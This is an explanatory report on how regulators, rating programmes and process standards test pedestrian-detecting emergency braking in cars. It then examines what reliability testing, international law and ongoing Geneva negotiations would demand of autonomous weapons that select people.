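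Narrowing the operating conditions reduces u directly. The operator of a warehouse robot can control the lighting and require everyone to wear the same vest. A carmaker can restrict a system to certain roads and weather, but it cannot control what pedestrians wear or how they move.

A small u can also hide a serious problem for particular people. If a detector never recognises one man on his mobility scooter, those misses add almost nothing to the total miss rate, but the detector misses him every time he crosses the road.

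## Do vehicle rules and crash tests ask for that evidence?

Vehicle rules and crash tests require only a small part of this evidence. They test whole cars, including their brakes, and the stricter ones also test in the dark. But they use a few standard dummies on dry tracks, and none requires a manufacturer to show how often its cars miss people in varied clothing or bad weather. Process standards, which describe how developers should look for hazards, match the list in the previous section more closely but set no pass mark.

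### The US standard

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. The text in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires automatic braking for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. In the tests, a car must warn the driver and brake without touching the dummy:

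| Dummy | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, in line with the car's centre | 10–60 km/h | day, night |
| Adult crossing from the right, nearer the car's edge | 10–60 km/h | day |
| Adult crossing quickly from the left | 10–60 km/h | day |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | day |
| Adult standing with their back to the car | 10–55 km/h | day, night |
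| Adult walking ahead of the car | 10–65 km/h | day, night |

Testers run each night scenario with low beams and again with high beams. Daylight means at least 2,000 lux and night means at most 0.2 lux, so the tests leave out lit streets at night, where 10 to 20 lux is typical. Passing in both conditions doesn't guarantee good results at light levels in between, since more street lighting did not always help in IIHS's clothing tests.

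The air temperature must be between 0 and 40 °C, the road dry and the sensors clean. Testing stops in rain, snow, fog or smoke.

NHTSA specifies an adult dummy the size of an average man and a child dummy representing a six- to seven-year-old. Both have black hair, a black top, blue legs and no facial features. The specification covers colour, infrared reflection and radar reflection, but not surface temperature. A car that relied on body heat could therefore miss an unheated dummy even if it would detect a person.

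The standard doesn't specify how many test runs to perform. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can then test a car at any speed within the standard's ranges, which makes it harder to tune a car to one test speed. Requiring no contact is strict, but a few runs without contact are weak evidence of reliability. If runs are independent, a car that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of completing ten without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% requires 299 runs without a failure.

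Small details of the set-up can also change how hard a test is. Carmakers complained that the child dummy could appear from behind the parked cars only 0.15 seconds before a narrow car had to start braking, compared with the 0.35 seconds they had calculated for the normal set-up. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) confirmed that the permitted positioning errors could reduce the gap between the car and the parked vehicles from 1 metre to 0.75. At 5 km/h, the dummy covers those 25 centimetres in 0.18 seconds. NHTSA changed the positioning rules to prevent this.

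FMVSS 127 has two tests for false braking, both run by day at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car's automatic braking system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking in either test. Neither test includes anything shaped like a person. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes truck drivers' complaints about braking triggered by guardrails and the shadows of bridges. Trucks use different systems, but these examples show that two tests can reveal little about false braking on the road.

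The standard also requires the car to notify the driver of malfunctions, including any performance loss from a blocked sensor. This partly meets the need for a system to identify when its detector is unreliable, but no test checks whether it does so when fog is the cause.

### A deadline that may move

Most manufacturers must comply with the automatic emergency braking requirements from 1 September 2029, and small-volume manufacturers a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving these dates to 2031 and 2032. As Jacob points out in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, the existing dates stand unless the agency completes the change. The proposal would also make technical changes to the testing and monitoring requirements.

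NHTSA's reason is that 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light during preliminary tests. IIHS data on earlier models are consistent with this. At night with low beams, those models had an average limit of 49 km/h, below the 60 km/h that FMVSS 127 requires for a crossing adult.

Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The carmakers' association welcomed the delay. The association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. In Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the association argues that the present standard would make cars brake unpredictably and could lead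 manufacturers to withdraw some models.

Cars can probably pass the pedestrian tests, at least with extra equipment. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that a research car with a thermal camera passed every pedestrian scenario, while three 2024 production cars failed two or more at night. This is weak evidence that ordinary cars could soon pass, because the camera's maker, Teledyne, was involved and a thermal camera's result depends on how warm the dummy is.

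The night requirement accounts for about a quarter of the standard's expected benefit. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save 517 to 638 equivalent lives a year, a measure that also counts prevented injuries, but 384 to 473 if pedestrian tests were run only by day. The difference is 133 to 165 equivalent lives a year, so weakening the night requirement would reduce the benefit by more than its share of the test runs suggests.

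### The United Nations regulation

Countries that apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152*, including those of the European Union, approve a car type before it goes on sale. The regulation took effect in January 2020 and is meant to prevent collisions with pedestrians or make them less severe. At lower speeds the car must avoid a pedestrian dummy, and at higher speeds it may hit the dummy, but no faster than a set limit.

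The pedestrian requirements cover vehicle speeds from 20 to 60 km/h and a dummy that crosses at 5 km/h in at least 2,000 lux. There is no night test. In other conditions, the system must not switch itself off without good reason, but the regulation sets no performance level.

Testers run each set-up twice. If the car fails once, they run it a third time, and it passes with two successes. No more than 10% of all pedestrian runs may fail. Suppose there are six set-ups and a car fails 10% of runs at random. It can pass with 12 successes, or with one failure and a successful repeat:

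0.9¹² + 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹² ≈ 62%

A car that fails one run in ten would therefore usually be approved. The rule makes sense if the aim is to avoid rejecting a good car because of one bad run, but passing it can't show that a car rarely fails.

The regulation has become stricter since 2020. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal for tougher pedestrian requirements, to be phased in from May 2024. Its *UN R152* (2020) records the addition of a bicycle test and a 2021 amendment that improved the assessment of false reactions. In the EU, automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists became compulsory for new car types in July 2024 and for all new cars in July 2026. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's consultation draft of *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) also aims to avoid or reduce harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

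Europe already has a compulsory but lenient daytime test, while the United States has a much stricter standard that won't apply before 2029.

### Safety ratings

Rating programmes cannot keep a car off the market, but buyers see their results. The programmes also give partial credit, so they can include tests that many cars would fail.

Euro NCAP, the European programme, reorganised its ratings for 2026 into four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Pedestrian braking belongs to crash avoidance. The standard scenarios in Euro NCAP's *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (2019) include an adult who walks into the car's path from the near side, lined up with a point 25% or 75% of the way across the car's front, and a child lined up with the middle. Euro NCAP also runs tests with adult pedestrians at night. The 2026 protocols give some credit for robustness when testers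 vary the standard scenarios. This is a step towards testing under domain shift, but it doesn't measure a miss rate in each condition.

In the IIHS night test, an adult dummy crosses in front of a car travelling at 20 or 40 km/h, or walks along the lane ahead of a car travelling at 40 or 60 km/h. Testers use both low and high beams. The rating depends mainly on how much the car slows, so a car can score well without avoiding every collision. Only the daytime test uses a child dummy. The 5,894 runs in the IIHS data mentioned above come to about 28 per car, spread over several scenarios, speeds and light conditions. Those runs are enough to compare cars, but far too few to show that a given car rarely fails.

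NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed updates to the US government's rating programme, including pedestrian braking, by one model year.

The table shows which conditions each programme's standard pedestrian tests cover:

| Programme | Night | Rain | Fog | Clothing | Children | Unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | yes | no | no | one outfit | by day | no |
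| UN Regulation 152 | no | no | no | not varied | no separate test | no |
| Euro NCAP | yes | no | no | not varied | yes | some variation |
| IIHS | yes | no | no | one outfit | by day | no |

### Better cars, tuned to the test

Standard dummies and dry tracks have advantages. If two cars face the same dummy at the same speed and in the same light, a difference in their results probably comes from the cars, whereas in rain it might come from the weather. A manufacturer can also repeat a published test during development and dispute a result that seems wrong, as carmakers did with the hidden child.

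Tests and public targets also seem to have pushed manufacturers to improve. In AAA's night tests, recent versions of four models did much better than the 2019 versions. IIHS introduced its night rating between those versions, which gave manufacturers a reason to use better cameras and software, though some of the improvement would have come without the rating.

In 2016, twenty carmakers voluntarily pledged to fit automatic braking to nearly all their American vehicles, and ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB* reports that the last of them met the final target in 2026. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph (16 km/h) in a single test from 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The pledge did not cover pedestrians, so it made automatic braking common without showing that it would work for someone on foot at night.

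Developers can also tune their systems to published tests. No rule prevents a developer from photographing the standard dummy thousands of times and adding the pictures to the training set. The car would then be tested on something it was trained on, which reliability tests are supposed to avoid. There is no public proof that a carmaker has done this. But the dummy in both the FMVSS 127 and IIHS tests wears a black top and blue trousers, so a manufacturer gains nothing in either test by making its cars recognise people in reflective workwear.

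Regulators could keep most of the repeatability and reduce the tuning. They could publish a long list of outfits, body types and light levels, then randomly pick a few combinations once the car's software is final. All cars tested in the same year could be tested on the same combinations, so the results would still be comparable. FMVSS 127 already does something similar with speed. Extending it to clothing would need more dummies and track time, but the added expense seems modest next to the $354 million a year NHTSA expects the standard to cost.

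### Standards for the development process

A pass-or-fail test checks what a finished car does in a few situations, while a process standard sets out what developers must do to find and reduce hazards and what evidence they must keep. Three process standards are relevant to person detectors.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but can't distinguish a dark coat from a dark hedge. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones through analysis, track tests and driving on public roads.

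Many developers did not know that reflective workwear was a hazard until IIHS and others published their results. Now that it is known, a carmaker that follows ISO 21448 should investigate whether its own cars have the problem. FMVSS 127 uses a fixed test, so its requirements stay the same until NHTSA amends the test dummy's clothing.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to specify what the training and test sets should contain, check that the sets contain it, and keep monitoring the system in use. For a person detector, this could mean requiring images of road workers at night and a test set that shares no recordings with the training set.

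UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision, so it doesn't cover ordinary emergency braking. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. A claim that the vehicle detects road workers would need test results, reasons to believe the tests represent real roads, and a plan for responding if later incidents contradict the claim.

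These standards address most of what a reliability test needs, including unfamiliar conditions and updates. But the developer chooses the acceptable miss rate, the slices and the amount of testing, and usually keeps the results private. An assessor can confirm that a company followed the process without showing that its detector works in fog. Fixed tests let anyone see what the car did, but only in a few conditions. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring manufacturers to publish miss rates for a set list of slices and repeating a random sample of the tests itself.

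### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. In the instructions for use, the supplier must state the system's accuracy, how it was measured, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Training and test data must suit the places and settings where people will use the system. The Act does not set a maximum miss rate.

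These duties do not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's type-approval rules, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles. An emergency braking system approved under Regulation 152 therefore doesn't have to meet Article 15 as well.

The Act does cover systems that identify people remotely by their gait, and classes them as high-risk. The duties for these systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into certain regulated products a year later. Amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

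The duty to declare accuracy could help buyers, but much depends on which measure suppliers declare. Article 15 does not specify whether the supplier of a gait system must declare its closed-set accuracy or its hit rate in an open-set search, which can be far lower.

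## What would testing have to show for weapons that select people by sensor features?

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. These are usually defined as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. If such a weapon selects people, a test of its person detector covers only a small part of what its user needs to know, because the law of war protects many of the people it might detect.

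### From a sensor pattern to a lawful target

An autonomous weapon needs a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that it treats as a target. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British non-profit Article 36, explains the idea with landmines. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kg. Its designers intend it for enemy soldiers, but civilians, animals and vehicles also fit the profile. Other weapons have profiles based on the heat and shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or the signal of a radar.

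Weight is a proxy for a soldier, and a poor one. A neural network can use many more features, but it still matches sensor data to a pattern. For a weapon that attacks people, three inferences have to hold before a match means a lawful target:

| Inference | How it can fail | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor pattern comes from a person | A goat or a sun-warmed rock fits the profile | Labelled sensor data from the conditions of use |
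| The person is the individual sought, or belongs to the category sought | A gait system picks the wrong passer-by, or a civilian's clothes resemble a uniform | People whose identity or membership the testers know |
| The person is a lawful target now | The soldier is wounded or surrendering | Staged scenes in which lawyers agree on the answer |

Suppose that 98% of a weapon's matches are people, 90% of those people belong to the enemy's forces, and 85% of those are lawful targets at that moment. If we ignore civilians who join the fighting, 75% of the matches are lawful targets (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85). A perfect person detector would raise this only to 76.5%.

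The last inference is the hardest to test. Attackers may not target civilians, except while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting, and may not target anyone who is wounded, sick or surrendering. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who acts for personal gain remains protected, but one who acts to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft.

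The two thieves may look the same on camera, so the same image can have two correct answers, and no amount of training on images would enable a detector to choose between them. Gestures can be ambiguous too. A soldier laying down a rifle may produce much the same sensor data as one about to raise it. Some states, including France and Belgium, regard a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, regard it as a request to talk.

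### A car's miss and a weapon's false match

A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit her, while a false detection usually causes only unnecessary braking. If a weapon that attacks people fails to detect its intended target, the target is left unharmed, which may endanger the attacker's own troops, while a false match can kill a civilian. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead to immediate lethal action without human input.

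The threshold rule that Taylor and colleagues proposed for road scenes therefore has to be reversed. Say one false match is as bad as μ missed targets, and the person matched is a lawful target with probability p. Attacking adds an expected harm of μ(1 − p), and holding fire adds p. Attacking is the lesser harm only if

p ≥ μ ÷ (1 + μ)

With μ = 19, p must be at least 95%, and with μ = 999, it must be at least 99.9%. A car that gives 19 times as much weight to misses as to false alarms should react when the probability that a person is present reaches 5%. The law of war does not set a value for μ, and anyone who objects to machines killing people at all would reject the calculation.

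Poor visibility can make such a weapon less likely to fire, because its detector finds fewer people. But misses are dangerous if the weapon relies on a second profile to hold fire when it detects, for example, civilians or an ambulance near the target. It would not hold fire for any bystander its detector missed, and children would probably be at the greatest risk, since detectors tend to miss them more often than adults.

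Article 36 also objects to these protective profiles because the law presumes that people are civilians in case of doubt, whereas a profile of protected people requires them to look protected. It also warns that commanders who trust such a safeguard may launch attacks in places where they would otherwise have held back.

### The case for prohibiting weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly, and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, but only where no civilians are present. It would also limit how long and over what area they operate, and require human supervision. Armed forces already observe many of these limits, since they mostly use autonomous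 weapons against missiles, radars and ships.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a ban on weapons that target people. So does Article 36, although its *Targeting people* (2019) stresses that such a ban would not address all the concerns about autonomous weapons.

The case for a ban rests partly on reliability. The ICRC argues that a general profile is unlikely to account for all the signs that a person is protected. Good test results on surrendering and wounded people would weaken this argument, but better person detection alone would not. The advocacy group Article 36 adds that training data may be biased, so a weapon could match people more often because of their age, race or gender. Testers could check for this by comparing false match rates across these groups.

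Other objections to these weapons would remain even if a machine recognised every civilian and every surrender, so testing can't refute them. The ICRC holds that human beings must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. Article 36 objects on moral grounds to reducing people to data points and killing them on that basis, whether they are soldiers or civilians.

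### The case for existing law

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) argues that critics who say autonomous weapons can't reliably tell lawful targets from protected people misunderstand the law. In Wood's view, the principle limits when, where and how commanders may use such weapons, but can't justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

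This argument doesn't require a good detector. A weapon that can't tell a soldier from a shepherd will not kill a shepherd if the area contains none. The user then depends less on the weapon's reliability and more on knowing who is in the area. But even keeping all civilians out would not protect a soldier inside the area who is wounded or wants to surrender.

Limits on where and when a weapon is active can greatly reduce the risk of a false match. Suppose a weapon falsely matches 0.1% of the protected people it encounters, and each false match is independent of the others. If 50 such people pass while it is active, the chance of at least one false match is about 5%. If 5,000 pass, the chance is over 99%. A test that measures only the rate per person would give the same result for both uses.

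The United Kingdom told other governments in 2019 that new technology could improve military decisions and allow more precise attacks with smaller warheads in cities. Some supporters of autonomous weapons go further and argue that machines might make fewer mistakes than soldiers, who get tired and frightened. That argument depends entirely on reliability, so testers would have to put soldiers and the weapon in the same situations and count the wrongful attacks by each. The soldiers would need to be free to wait, move closer or call out, as they can in reality.

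Weapons and soldiers with the same error rate could still pose different risks. If one soldier misreads a gesture, the next may understand it, but a thousand weapons with the same software may all misread it. Testing soldiers advised by a detector would also be worthwhile. If they made fewer errors than soldiers or weapons alone, a low error rate for the weapon would not be a good reason to remove the soldier.

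### Verifying the target actually attacked

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into four parts:

1. gathering information about the target
2. assessing how reliable the information is
3. deciding whether the target is lawful
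4. confirming that the person or object about to be attacked is the one to which all this applies

The duty therefore concerns a specific person or object, not a category. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari's shorter version of the argument, gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. They are lawful targets as a category, but the attacker must still know that the vehicle the sensor detected is a launcher and not an ice-cream van.

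Someone who chooses a specific target can complete all four parts of the duty before launching a weapon. If the weapon chooses the target, the user has no specific target to check at activation, so the weapon has to perform the last part. The ICRC instead expects users to make sure at activation that every possible strike will be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can complete the duty at that point. If humans had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a position the ICRC does not take.

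How much a test has to show depends on the proxy, meaning the sensor feature that stands in for the legal category of target. Sari compares two weapons that attack objects. The Israeli Harpy searches an area for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile radars and dives at a match. That signal itself defines the target category. An idealised weapon based on another Israeli munition, the SPICE-250, recognises types of target from learned visual features, so its reliability depends on how well those features match the legal category. Selecting people would be harder still, because no visible feature makes someone a lawful target in every situation.

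Sari describes three ways to comply with the duties that remain after activation, and each would need a different test:

- **The weapon returns the decision to a person.** Testers would have to measure how often operators notice a wrong match in the time and with the sensor data they have. This option slows the attack.
- **The weapon makes the judgment itself.** It would have to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, which Sari says current systems can't do.
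- **The weapon breaks off whenever an attack raises a question it can't handle.** Testers would have to count the cases in which it should have broken off but did not.

The last option is the least technically demanding, but the weapon must still detect when to stop. Current methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs are weak, especially when the detector has missed someone.

The law requires feasible effort, not infallibility, and states disagree about how certain an attacker must be. Norway's military manual requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful, while French and Spanish doctrine requires reasonable certainty. Sari thinks the necessary level of certainty depends on the military advantage and on the risk posed by a mistake.

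If these standards are treated as probabilities, a weapon can meet them in one place and fail them in another. For example, a weapon might match 90% of the lawful targets it encounters and 1% of everyone else. More than half of its matches are correct if lawful targets make up more than about 1.1% of the people it encounters, but at least 95% are correct only if lawful targets make up at least 17%. The weapon might reach 95% at a frontline position and fall far short in a town, even with the same hit rate and false match rate in both places.

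### What the US directive and weapons reviews require

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests during development and before use. These must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The design must also let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

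An earlier Department of Defense version said that the measures would "ensure" this performance. In an annotated copy published by CNAS (2023), an American think tank, Paul Scharre calls the new wording, "sufficient confidence", a softer requirement. The new wording is more accurate statistically, because no finite test can ensure that a weapon will work. But it means little without a maximum error rate and a stated confidence level.

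The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the version before 2023 did not require a human "in the loop" either. Developers had to pass a demanding review by senior officials unless the weapon was exempt. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the current version an inadequate response to ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns. Stricter tests would address only some of these concerns.

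Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, reviewers must be able to anticipate how an autonomous weapon will behave in normal or expected use. States must also repeat the review if a change, such as new machine-learning software, affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

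Reviewers would need to know what else fits the weapon's target profile, as well as how often the weapon finds its intended targets. The non-profit Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine. If developers test it only on armoured vehicles and tell commanders that it attacks nothing else, the commanders will not know that it also attacks civilian cars. With machine learning, false matches may not resemble the target in any way a person would notice, so testers can't rely on intuition to choose which harmless objects or people to include.

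Each state conducts its own weapons reviews and checks a weapon only against existing law, so these reviews can't settle whether governments should ban weapons that target people. The ICRC considers reviews essential but not a substitute for international limits.

### Testing for a battlefield

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists problems with the realism, availability and adequacy of data, and warns that it is unknown how opaque AI components will perform in untested scenarios. It recommends testing repeatedly throughout development, combining the evidence and continuing to check a weapon's trustworthiness over time.

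The general requirements for a reliability test apply here too, but the most important figure is the false match rate among protected people. To show that this rate is below 1% for surrendering soldiers, testers would need 299 independent encounters without a false match, the same number as for a detector's misses. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. They would have to repeat the test for wounded people and civilians, and for different clothing, weather and light.

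Testers can stage many of these encounters with volunteers and no live weapon. The volunteers can kneel, lie still or raise their hands, but they might not move the way injured or terrified people do. Lawyers would have to agree on the right answer in each scene before the test. If they can't agree on a scene, testers can't calculate an error rate for it, and leaving out all such scenes would make the weapon look more reliable than it is.

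Testers could also run the targeting software in the field without letting it control any weapon, then compare its matches with what investigators later learn about the people concerned. The conditions would be more realistic, but investigators may never learn whether someone in a distant recording was a fighter. If they keep only the clear cases, the measured error rate will probably be too low.

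Conditions on a battlefield also change faster than on most roads. People who wore civilian clothes last month may now wear old army coats for warmth, and smoke or damaged buildings can change a scene within minutes. Opponents have a reason to deceive the weapon, so error rates measured before deployment may not hold once they have encountered it. The ICRC therefore considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

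Users could restrict a weapon to the conditions in which it passed its tests and stop using it when those conditions change. This is easier for a weapon that attacks radars at sea than for one that attacks people in a town, where the relevant conditions include who is present and what they intend. Testing the second kind of weapon would require reliable evidence on the legal status of the people it encounters, and testers have no established way to collect enough of it.

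### What governments agreed in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to begin developing international rules on lethal autonomous weapons. Government experts have two years to draft an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The instrument could become a binding protocol, but the states did not commit to that.

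Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

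Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

The experts have yet to decide whether to prohibit weapons that target people, how much human control to require, and how reliable a permitted weapon must be. In their draft text of June 2026, they asked for the functions that select and attack targets to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable", as the Lieber Institute reports. That wording does not specify a maximum error rate, test conditions or who should run the tests.
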